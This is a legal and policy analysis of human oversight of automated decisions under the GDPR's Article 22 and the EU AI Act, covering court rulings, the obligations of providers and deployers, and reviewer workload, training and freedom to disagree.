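In its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when a machine produces a score and someone else acts on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its calculation fell outside Article 22 of the GDPR because the lenders made the decisions.

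The Court rejected this argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan cases. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as a decision, because the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a calculation that only SCHUFA understood.

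The Court did not say how strong the reliance must be, and left the German court to apply the test. The same reasoning could apply to hiring. If the chain's recruiters follow the ranking almost every time, a court might treat the ranking as the decision.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in its rulings of 4 April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud that its software had helped to identify. It argued that humans had made these decisions, because a specialist team had examined the cases and two employees had to agree before it permanently closed an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not established what qualifications and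 knowledge they had.

The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches, but a two-person check adds little if both people accept the software's suspicion. Uber described a procedure in which two employees had to agree, but it did not prove what they contributed.

Humans had a smaller role in Ola's case. The lower court had found that software deducted money without human intervention from drivers' earnings for trips it classified as invalid. Ola's software also assigned drivers fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. The appeal court held that Ola used these in automated decisions and had to give the drivers information about them.

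In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over other deactivations, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, its French counterpart. Uber's software had blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The authority found that there was no human intervention at all in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning money on the platform. The systems operated between 2018 and 2022, according to PPC Land (2026). The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber is appealing, and it says people now take part in these decisions, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026).

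### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A bank could then automate loan approvals without having to show that its staff couldn't handle them. Applicants could still ask for human intervention afterwards.

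Unlike the package's changes to the AI Act, its changes to the GDPR have not become law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. On 17 November, Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned, and reported a European Trade Union Institute study's conclusion that the package would weaken workers' data protection rights. For now, Article 22 applies in its original form, though the UK has already relaxed its own version.

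### What each test misses

The table compares the two tests for five arrangements. The last concerns a self-employed plumber who applies for a business loan.

| Arrangement | High-risk under the AI Act? | Solely automated under Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter reads every file and treats the ranking as one consideration | Yes | No |
| Recruiter approves every ranking unread | Yes | Yes, but hard to prove |
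| Program sends rejections by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Tool sorts attachments into folders | No, if the provider's assessment holds | No significant decision |
| Software refuses the plumber's loan using only business data | No, on the Commission's reading | Probably |

A company can appear to comply with Article 22 by adding a reviewer who does almost nothing, and if nobody challenges this, applicants lose the article's protection. Levitina points out that such a company might also decide that it needn't tell people about the automation. An applicant who doesn't know that a program ranked her is unlikely to question the quality of the review. The Amsterdam court rejected a review of this kind, but only after drivers sued, and Uber held much of the evidence about the reviewers.

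Levitina also argues that the GDPR lacks quality requirements for the human part of a decision. She proposes that companies assess their reviewers' competence and performance in the same impact assessments that cover the software. This would produce evidence before a dispute arises, but a regulator would still need to check the results because the company would be assessing itself.

A list of purposes can miss harmful uses. Annex III includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not car insurance, although a night-shift worker who can't afford the premium could lose her job if no buses run when she needs them. The plumber in the table is outside the list because the Commission doesn't regard scoring a sole trader on business data alone as evaluating a natural person, even though a refusal could put him out of business. Article 22 may protect him, since information about a sole trader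 is usually personal data. Article 22 also covers automated calculations too simple to count as AI, such as the income averaging in Robodebt.

The European Commission must review the list every year and can add uses to it, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. New kinds of harm may therefore go unregulated for some time. Ebers argues that the list can also include too much. A program whose rankings recruiters barely look at is in the same class as one that makes hiring decisions alone.

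The main advantage of the purpose test is that it applies before a system harms anyone, and a deployer can't escape the duties by having a person sign off on the system's decisions. The test also covers software that influences a decision without making it, as most rankings and scores do. The automation test depends on how a decision is actually made, and it applies in any field and to any software. It doesn't affect companies whose staff really decide, and it gives people a right they can enforce themselves.

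The purpose test is the better way to decide which systems need oversight, because a reviewer's presence is weak evidence that a decision is safe. Article 22 is still worth keeping for the plumber and others whom the list leaves out. Classifying a system as high-risk doesn't ensure that anyone can oversee it well, which depends largely on how the provider builds it.

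## What providers must build into a system

An overseer can act only on the information a system shows her and through the controls it gives her. Article 14(1) of the AI Act therefore requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A provider of hiring software probably does not meet this requirement if its only provision for oversight is a line in the manual telling recruiters to stay alert.

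Under Recital 73 of the Act, the system should, where appropriate, have operating limits that it cannot override and help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. The hiring program could, for example, be limited to 50 rejection letters a day until a recruiter has looked at a sample. It could also alert the recruiter when it has rejected three times as many applicants from one school as it did last month, and show her the files.

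### Measures that fit the risk

Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The Act doesn't specify how to measure these factors. Autonomy matters because a program that sends rejection letters by itself harms an applicant unless somebody stops it, whereas a recruiter can disagree with a program that only advises. Context matters because a recruiter can read every application when there are 20, but not when there are 3,000 and a deadline is close. In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's supervisory agency for AI advises that the less a person can oversee a system, the stricter its checks and governance should be (AESIA, 2025).

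The provider can build a measure into the system, if technically feasible, or identify a measure for the deployer to carry out. In the hiring program, a built-in measure might hold every letter until someone approves it. The deployer might have a second recruiter read the files of applicants with foreign qualifications, which the provider can't arrange because it doesn't employ the recruiters. The provider must identify both kinds of measure before it sells the system.

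Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act allows "either one or both" of two kinds of oversight measure, those the provider builds in and those it leaves to the deployer. The provider still can't leave everything to the deployer, because Article 14(1) requires a design that people can oversee and Article 9 puts design controls ahead of instructions. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a note from the German technology association VDE, points out that the provider must also include an assessment of its oversight measures in the technical documentation. A regulator can then ask why the provider left a measure to the deployer when it could have built it in.

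AESIA's guide asks providers to build mechanisms for different levels of autonomy and lets the deployer choose among them. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person approve each action, even when there are many. It advises against systems that act first and rely on someone to reverse the action, because harm to people's rights can be hard to undo. This is good advice for decisions that take effect immediately, but at high volume people may approve files without reading them, so a commensurate oversight measure must account for how many files one person can read.

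### The five abilities

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the provider must give overseers "as appropriate and proportionate". Because the wording concerns what overseers are able to do, a provider doesn't break the rule every time a recruiter misses an error, but it does if the recruiter had no means of finding it.

The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. The hiring program's provider supplies test results and a screen that compares today's rejections with last month's. With these, the recruiter might notice that the program has begun to rank everyone with a two-column CV near the bottom. The recruiter can't monitor problems the provider didn't foresee, because no display tracks them.

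An AI system may fail to detect a problem. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU institutions' use of personal data, examines such failures. In one case, in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. Even a system that registers high uncertainty will carry on unless its designers have given it a way to hand over to a person. A benefits program, for example, could refer a case to an official whenever someone's income records conflict with what they declared.

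EDPS also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that an organisation installs automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can only judge whether the results are acceptable in general. For example, a recruiter can't recompute a ranking of 3,000 people, but she can tell something is wrong if an experienced store manager comes last.

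Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is less than preventing it, as VDE's note summarises the requirement. A recruiter can know about the bias and still trust the ranking. Rather than only display a warning, the provider can require her to enter her own assessment before seeing the applicant's rank, which EDPS suggests for work that isn't urgent. This safeguard fails if she enters a quick guess just to see the rank. AESIA recommends a mode, for use only in test environments, that produces deliberate errors to check whether people notice them.

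To interpret a score correctly, the recruiter needs to know what it measures. Suppose the program gives an applicant 80. She may think he has an 80% chance of doing well in the job, when in fact he scored higher than 80% of past applicants. If all the past applicants were weak, the two readings lead to very different decisions. The provider should explain the scale on the screen where the score appears. AESIA also recommends counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result, such as "with a food hygiene certificate, this applicant would have ranked 40th". However, even a clear explanation can make people trust a wrong result more. The EDPS also warns that small design choices, such as colours, can push an operator towards accepting an output too quickly.

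The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. In the ordinary sense of these words, a recruiter disregards a ranking if she leaves it on the screen and ignores it. She overrides it if she puts a rejected applicant on the interview list, and reverses it if she withdraws a rejection already sent to an applicant. Each action needs its own control, so a provider that offers only "approve" and "return to queue" buttons has not properly supplied any of them.

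Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services ran a program that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category but could seldom do so in practice. EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to make changes, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The program also presented its results in a way that made them hard to check against a jobseeker's circumstances. A better interface would have solved that last problem, but a program's provider can't make managers permit changes.

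Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. If the recruiter finds that the program is rejecting everyone from one postcode, she can stop it while an engineer looks for the cause. But if the button stops the ranking and not the letter queue, the rejection letters will still go out.

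### The instructions for use

Much of what the overseer needs to know comes from the instructions for use, which must accompany every high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists their minimum contents. The table shows how the items most relevant to oversight apply to the hiring program.

| Required information | Possible entry for the hiring program | Use in oversight |
|---|---|---|
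| Expected accuracy, and known circumstances that affect it | Less accurate on scanned CVs | The recruiter reads scanned CVs herself |
| Performance for specific groups, when appropriate | Wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants with an employment gap and 2% of others | She looks more closely at rejected applicants with gaps |
| Help with interpreting outputs, where applicable | A score of 80 means higher than 80% of past applicants | She doesn't read it as a chance of success |
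| Human oversight measures | How to hold, change and withdraw a rejection | She can correct a mistake |
| How to collect and interpret the logs, where relevant | How to retrieve the original ranking and later changes | An analyst can find repeated errors |

Article 13 requires the instructions to be clear and comprehensible to the deployer, which here is the supermarket chain as an organisation. The instructions can meet that standard and still remain in the legal department, where the recruiter never sees them. The provider can reduce this risk by repeating the system's important limits on her screen, for example in a notice beside every scanned CV.

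The provider must report how accurate the system is and describe the oversight measures, but the list does not explicitly require it to report the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that overseers catch and correct. The chain could learn that the program wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants without learning whether recruiters in the provider's tests noticed any of these errors.

### The insulin pump

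AESIA's guide applies Article 14 to an invented but realistic smart insulin pump for people with a chronic disease. The system collects a patient's blood values and proposes the next dose. A doctor approves or adjusts the dose before the patient refills the pump with that amount and administers it. AESIA chose a human-in-the-loop arrangement because a wrong dose could harm the patient immediately, and nobody can remove insulin once it is in the body.

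The provider supplies the screens, the approval step and a way to switch the system off. Doctors see the medical information they need to judge whether doses are working, while technicians see the same information from a technical point of view. The system explains the doses to patients in language a doctor would use at a check-up. It also records the dose it proposed and the dose the doctor chose, so that someone can later see where they differed.

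The organisation using the pump sets up a team that covers treatment, technical operation and risk. Its procedures include monitoring the patient's values and responding to alerts from the system or the patient. Doctors, technicians and patients receive training and continuing evaluation. AESIA stresses that this matters most after an update, such as one that changes the timing of doses.

The guide introduces the pump by warning that, without a doctor's check, a physical fault could make the device misread the patient's blood and the patient could inject the wrong dose. In the worked example, a doctor does check each dose, but against blood values that the system itself has collected. If the faulty sensor reports a glucose level that is far too high but medically plausible, the system will propose a large dose and it will look correct to the doctor. She could catch the error if the reading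 were absurd, or if the patient reported feeling well.

The doctor therefore needs evidence from a source other than the same sensor, such as a finger-prick test before an unusually large dose. The provider could design the system so that it does not propose such a dose until someone enters a second reading. Another doctor looking at the same screen would help much less.

### When nobody can act in time

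In AESIA's pump example, treatment can wait for a doctor. If another pump adjusted its dose every five minutes, a doctor who had to approve each change would receive 288 requests a day for each patient. The approval step would then either delay treatment or become meaningless.

Article 14 specifies no reaction time, but its requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system implies one. The overseer has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it before the harm occurs. For example, if an alarm takes four minutes to wake a patient, who then needs two minutes to understand it and one to stop her pump, the response takes seven minutes. A pump that can deliver a dangerous dose in five minutes could harm her before she stops it, even if she makes no mistakes.

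People also take longer to respond when they have had nothing to do. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that she was too distracted to act in time and, according to the EDPS, that Uber's design did not adequately ensure that she was overseeing the car. Uber had relied on her to stay ready for an emergency through long periods when the car needed nothing from her.

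When a person can't react fast enough, a provider can slow the system down, for example by having a hiring program hold each rejection for a day instead of an hour. It can also add limits that work without human intervention, such as a maximum hourly insulin dose that the AI can't change. People can still set these limits in advance and review the results afterwards, but neither lets them stop a wrong dose while it is being given.

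The provider should therefore not count on real-time intervention when it calculates the residual risk of such a system. If other controls can't make that risk acceptable, the provider shouldn't sell the system for that use.

### Stopping without causing harm

Stopping the hiring program is fairly safe, because applicants just wait a few more days for an answer. Stopping an insulin pump can be dangerous, because a patient with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin. A self-driving car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash.

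This is why Article 14(4) refers to a halt "in a safe state". The provider has to work out what should continue when the AI stops. For the automatic pump, the safe state might be a steady rate of insulin that the doctor set beforehand. For the car, it might be a controlled stop on the hard shoulder. AESIA advises that every system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan for restoring the process it supported. In AESIA's own pump example, such a plan could have the doctor calculate doses by hand.

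Handing control to a person is a safe state only if the person can take over. When automation failed on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the pilots could not manage the aircraft, and it crashed. EDPS attributes this partly to the pilots' reliance on the automated systems and inadequate training on them. Likewise, a stop function that returns control to a doctor at 3 a.m. is safe only if the doctor is awake and knows the patient's usual dose.

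An insulin pump's stop button can work and still leave the patient without insulin if no backup takes over. Testing the button separately from the backup can miss this problem. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor could carry out. Its seven checks for human oversight include whether an operator can take control at any time and whether tamper-evident logs record the system's actions. The paper places backup components and the transfer of control to a person after a failure under technical robustness, so an assessor who used only the oversight list could approve such a pump.

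Buscemi and colleagues also classify all seven oversight checks as controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and none as tests of how the system behaves. An assessor can use these checks to confirm that an override exists, but would have to observe users to learn whether, for example, a tired nurse can find it in ten seconds.

### The draft standard

Engineers need more detail than Article 14 gives, and a European standard is meant to supply it. The draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight in every sector, so the same document would apply to hiring programs and insulin pumps. Its contents list, which appears in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, names three categories of measure. The examples in the table are based on the ordinary meaning of each category's name.

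| Category in the draft | Hiring program | Automatic insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | An analyst examines last month's rejections | A doctor examines last week's doses |
| Alert-triggered intervention | A recruiter responds to a sudden rise in rejections | A patient responds to a low-glucose alarm |
| Continuous monitoring | A recruiter watches letters as they enter the queue | A nurse watches a hospital patient's readings |

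Retrospective review takes the least attention but comes too late for the people already affected. Alerts let the overseer do other work, but they depend on the system detecting the problem, so a faulty glucose sensor can disable both an insulin pump and its alarm. Continuous monitoring can reveal faults that no alarm covers if the person watching stays attentive.

The draft also has headings for "Reaction timeframe", "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and "Overload and conflict", none of which Article 14 mentions. Others cover testing for automation bias and the transition to a safe state, and there are separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. "Limitations on residual risk" comes under the measures that providers leave to deployers. The headings cover the right problems but set no figures, such as how many alerts an hour one person can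 handle.

Providers can't yet rely on the draft. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. Marcelin (2026), in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a European Parliament research note, reported that month that only the quality management standard had been published and the rest were still in development. Older guides, including AESIA's and VDE's, refer to prEN 18229-1, which was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. A standards list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now shows a separate part for each subject.

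The European Commission has also been slow to explain the requirement. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk, and guidance on how to comply had not yet been published, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026).

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing features such as their faces with a database, usually from a distance and without their active involvement. Suppose the law permits a football club to check spectators against photographs of banned fans. If the system matches a man at the gate to one of the photographs, the club may not turn him away on that basis until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed the match.

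*Recital 73* allows the two people to work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. The guard who received the alert can therefore be one of the two, although he has already seen the system's answer. It may be enough for the system to log both checks automatically.

The rule requiring a second check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so the police are exempt only if a law provides for it. A second check can take time that an officer doesn't have, for example if a suspect is about to board a train. But the exception can also remove the check where an error would do the most damage, since a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, whereas a falsely matched football fan misses a game.

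The second person adds less when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 1% of false matches (10% of 10%). If their errors are correlated, the share is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each reviewer's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

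| Correlation between errors | False matches that both confirm, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still catches almost half of the errors that one reviewer would let through, but more than five times as many get through as would if the errors were independent. Requiring both reviewers to agree also rejects more genuine matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of genuine matches and their errors are independent, the share lost rises from 10% to 19%.

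Two people checking the same facial match may make the same mistake for many reasons. They see the same blurred image, and the system selects the face in the database that most resembles it, so a false match is likely to be a lookalike. If the screen also displays "98% similar", both start with the same suggestion that the match is correct. If one reviewer manages the other, the subordinate may defer to the manager's judgment.

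The EDPS distinguishes two ways to organise such a check. In a sequential check, the second person reviews the first person's decision, which suits work that allows time for reflection. In a parallel check, both decide without knowing the other's answer, so the first judgement can't influence the second. Article 14(5) requires the checks to be separate but doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first answer. The parallel check fits the purpose better, and the provider can enforce it by hiding each reviewer's answer until both have decided.

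Hiding the answers doesn't make a blurred image clearer. The provider could also hide the similarity score and give the reviewers other photographs of the banned fan from different angles. The club could ask the man at the gate for his identity card, which would settle most cases better than having a third person look at the same picture.

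## What deployers must give the people who oversee

A provider can put a working override button on the recruiter's screen, but only her employer can give her time to read the file and permission to use the button. Article 26 of the AI Act therefore gives deployers their own duties. For the supermarket chain and its hiring program, these duties begin on 2 December 2027, the same day as the provider's.

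### The deployer's duties under Article 26

Article 26 of the Act, available in full on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to choose overseers who are competent, trained and authorised to do the job, and to give them the support they need. The Act doesn't define how much of each is "necessary", and it lets deployers organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has identified. The chain therefore decides how many recruiters do the work, how long they get for each file and whom they report to.

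The chain must also make sure that its staff follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions require recruiters to read every scanned CV themselves, the chain must arrange for them to do so. If the chain controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the program's purpose. It would probably break this rule if it uploaded only the first page of each CV.

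Deployers must monitor the system while they use it. Suppose the recruiter notices that the program rejects almost everyone who attended a school for deaf pupils, although the chain has followed the instructions. The chain must suspend the program and, without undue delay, inform the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor. This duty begins when the chain has "reason to consider" that normal use may present a risk, so it needn't wait for proof. The Act uses product-safety law's definition of such a risk, which is potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A single odd ranking would rarely meet that definition. After a serious incident, such as a death, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

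Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, employers must tell workers and their representatives. The chain must tell applicants that it uses such a system to help decide about them. An applicant who knows about the program can complain, which may alert the recruiter to a mistake that her screen doesn't show.

The European Union's 2026 amendment requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, but it did not change the article's wording.

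### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

The amendment did change Article 4, which covers every provider and deployer of AI, including a bakery that writes its newsletter with a chatbot. The article concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), organisations had to do what they could from 2 February 2025 to bring their staff up to "a sufficient level" of literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but they needn't guarantee any specific level for any individual.

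The legislators explained in recital 8 that the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that organisations need no certificates, standardised courses or AI officer. It still advises them to keep training records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

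This change doesn't lower the standard for people who oversee high-risk systems. A one-hour introduction to AI might satisfy Article 4, but it would hardly give the recruiter the "necessary" competence and training under Article 26. Article 4 already applies to the chain, but Article 26 doesn't until December 2027. Until then, the GDPR's test of meaningful human involvement partly substitutes for Article 26.

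### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 26 lists what an overseer must have but doesn't explain when those things are enough to reduce risk. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Suppose the hiring program misreads a Polish school certificate and rejects a qualified applicant. The recruiter can stop the rejection letter only if she meets all four conditions.

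Causal power means she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. If she marks the ranking as wrong and the letter goes out anyway, she is only an observer. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options", a term they also use for cases where a workplace routinely ignores what the overseer does. The EDPS gives an example from 2020, when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

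Epistemic access means the overseer knows enough about the situation to choose the right action. A recruiter who doesn't know that the program misreads Polish certificates, and can't open the originals, has no reason to stop a rejection letter. She doesn't need to understand every calculation the program makes.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. A recruiter in her tenth hour of reviewing may have a certificate in front of her and fail to take it in. Sterz and colleagues say that work so dull that a normal person can't help daydreaming also undermines self-control, so self-control depends partly on how the employer designs the job.

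An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. If her bonus depends on filling a vacancy by Friday, she may notice a mistake and let it pass. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one person has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness. These tasks conflict when the only way to correct unfairness is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper.

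Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for failing another. Even a well-trained recruiter can't save the applicant if the button is broken. Small weaknesses also add up. If each of the four conditions held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 66% (0.9⁴). In practice they aren't independent, because a tired recruiter also tends to know less about the file.

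The first three conditions are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". A recruiter who could not have known about the mistake therefore isn't morally responsible for it. People seem to share part of this intuition. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This finding is about how responsible people feel, so it isn't evidence that a meaningful choice prevents crashes.

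The definition's weak point is its use of vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness because overseeing a factory robot requires different powers and knowledge from overseeing a university admissions tool. Such vagueness is reasonable in a general theory, but an employer can't use the definition to plan staff shifts.

### From the conditions to a workplace

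Two data protection authorities have written more practical advice. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions that builds on the EDPS's 2025 report. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, released *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) as a consultation draft in March 2025 and published the final guidance that July, as it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The draft explains when a person's involvement is real enough to keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Both the checklist and the Dutch draft address the problems an employer has to solve to comply with Article 26, though neither is an official interpretation of it.

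| Condition | What the employer can provide | Example from the two authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to change and stop decisions | A job description that explicitly permits overrides (EDPS) |
| Epistemic access | Information, training and time | Access to facts that the algorithm doesn't use (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) |
| Self-control | A manageable workload | A maximum number of cases per shift (EDPS) |
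| Fitting intentions | No pressure to agree with the system | Training that doesn't steer decisions towards company interests (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) |

### Time and workload

Workload determines how many reviewers a deployer needs. For example, if a system produces 1,000 decisions a day and a person needs six minutes to review each one properly, the reviews take 100 hours a day. If each reviewer can spend seven hours a day on them, the deployer needs 15 reviewers.

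Suppose a deployer employs three reviewers to check 1,000 decisions a day. They have 21 hours a day between them, or about 76 seconds per decision. If they spend six minutes on each, they will review 210 decisions and leave 790 unreviewed.

| Reviewers at work | Time per decision if they review all 1,000 | Decisions they can review at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.3 minutes | All 1,000 |
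| 10 | 4.2 minutes | 700 |
| 5 | 2.1 minutes | 350 |
| 3 | 1.3 minutes | 210 |

A recruiter can open a file and check that it belongs to the right applicant in 76 seconds, but she can't also read the CV, compare it with the ranking and call a former employer. If 50 of the 1,000 decisions are difficult and need half an hour each, those alone take 25 hours, more than the three reviewers have for all 1,000. Fifteen reviewers could handle the same 50 files and still have about five minutes for each of the others.

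Even 15 people may be too few. If staff are away for 15% of working days because of holidays, illness and training, the deployer must employ 18 people to have 15 at work. If staff can concentrate for only five hours a day, it needs 20 at work.

The result depends heavily on the six minutes. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens states that there is no ideal amount of time, because it depends on the decision. It suggests going through the process with reviewers several times to estimate how long they take. The files in such a trial should include known mistakes so that the employer learns how long its staff need to find an error, which is more useful than knowing how quickly they can approve files.

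The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. It leaves the numbers to the organisation. Daily targets set a minimum workload instead, which rewards reviewers for reading less.

The AI Act also sets no minimum time per case. But if the provider's instructions are based on six minutes per file, a deployer with three reviewers would struggle to show that it had followed them. A deployer that can't afford 15 reviewers could slow the system down or send fewer decisions to people. If it sends fewer, it should record that nobody checked the rest, so that nobody counts them as reviewed.

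### Information and training

More time helps only if the reviewer also has relevant information. In one example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer because he clocked in late, but the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment that day. A reviewer who could see only the clock-in times would have agreed with the algorithm, however long she spent on the case.

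More information isn't always better. An algorithm may use thousands of data points, which would overwhelm anyone reading them. Asking the person concerned for documents can also burden them, or worry them even if they have done nothing wrong. The Dutch authority therefore recommends teaching reviewers when a request is useful and how it affects the person who receives it.

Training has to cover the particular system as well as the job. The EDPS describes a risk assessment tool for severe partner violence, in use in the Basque Country since 2010. Judges and police officers, though experienced in their own work, reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the tool's results, and in some instances they followed its recommendations without evaluating them critically.

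The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real examples of the system's failures, because research has found that seeing failures firsthand during training can reduce automation bias. For the recruiter, this could mean an afternoon with 40 old applications, ten of which the program ranked wrongly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that reviewers should know how often the algorithm makes mistakes and how its output changes when an input changes. If no one can master both the subject and the software, the authority suggests using a team. For instance, a doctor could judge the diagnosis while a colleague who knows the software judges whether it is working normally.

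Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals gain this kind of knowledge largely through relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. Banks warns that a confident-looking AI output may discourage them from asking a colleague. The essay draws on existing research and doesn't test the idea on overseers. But if the chain's rota has each recruiter review files alone at home, the one who has noticed the problem with Polish certificates may never mention it to the others.

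### Freedom to disagree

The Polish employment advisers described earlier were formally allowed to change a jobseeker's category, and details reported by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens help explain why they rarely did. The advisers' handbook stated that the system recorded every change. An adviser from the pilot study recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct its results, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Advisers did not have to explain why they had accepted a wrong category.

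Yet employers have good reasons to record overrides. The EDPS checklist recommends recording and analysing all of them, partly because they can reveal faults in the system or in the reviewers' judgement. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can either improve or weaken oversight. A reviewer who has to justify her decisions may pay more attention, but she may also leave a wrong output alone to avoid writing a report.

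Making agreement take as much effort as disagreement could ease this conflict. The chain could ask the recruiter to write a sentence explaining each override and each of an equal number of randomly chosen approvals. The Dutch authority would also protect reviewers from punishment for honest mistakes but still let the employer check the quality of their work.

Staff can feel pressure without being threatened. The EDPS cites a study in which the European Commission's research centre ran hiring and lending experiments with 1,400 professionals. The participants were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. A policy that permits overrides may therefore change little if staff believe that managers want something else. *Design Considerations for Human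 Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that overseers are more likely to have appropriate intentions if their work is motivating and satisfying, but accepts that design may not stop someone with a conflicting interest.

### Escalation

A recruiter who finds that the program has misread a fifth Polish certificate can't fix the problem file by file. She needs a named person who can suspend the program and contact the provider, because the duties to suspend and report fall on the chain as an organisation. If her only contact is a general IT helpdesk, the program may keep rejecting people for weeks after she notices the fault.

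The EDPS recommends a written procedure for cases where two overseers disagree, or where an overseer disagrees with a high-confidence output from the system. The procedure should include a tie-breaker and, where necessary, a route to senior management. Overseers should also have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault.

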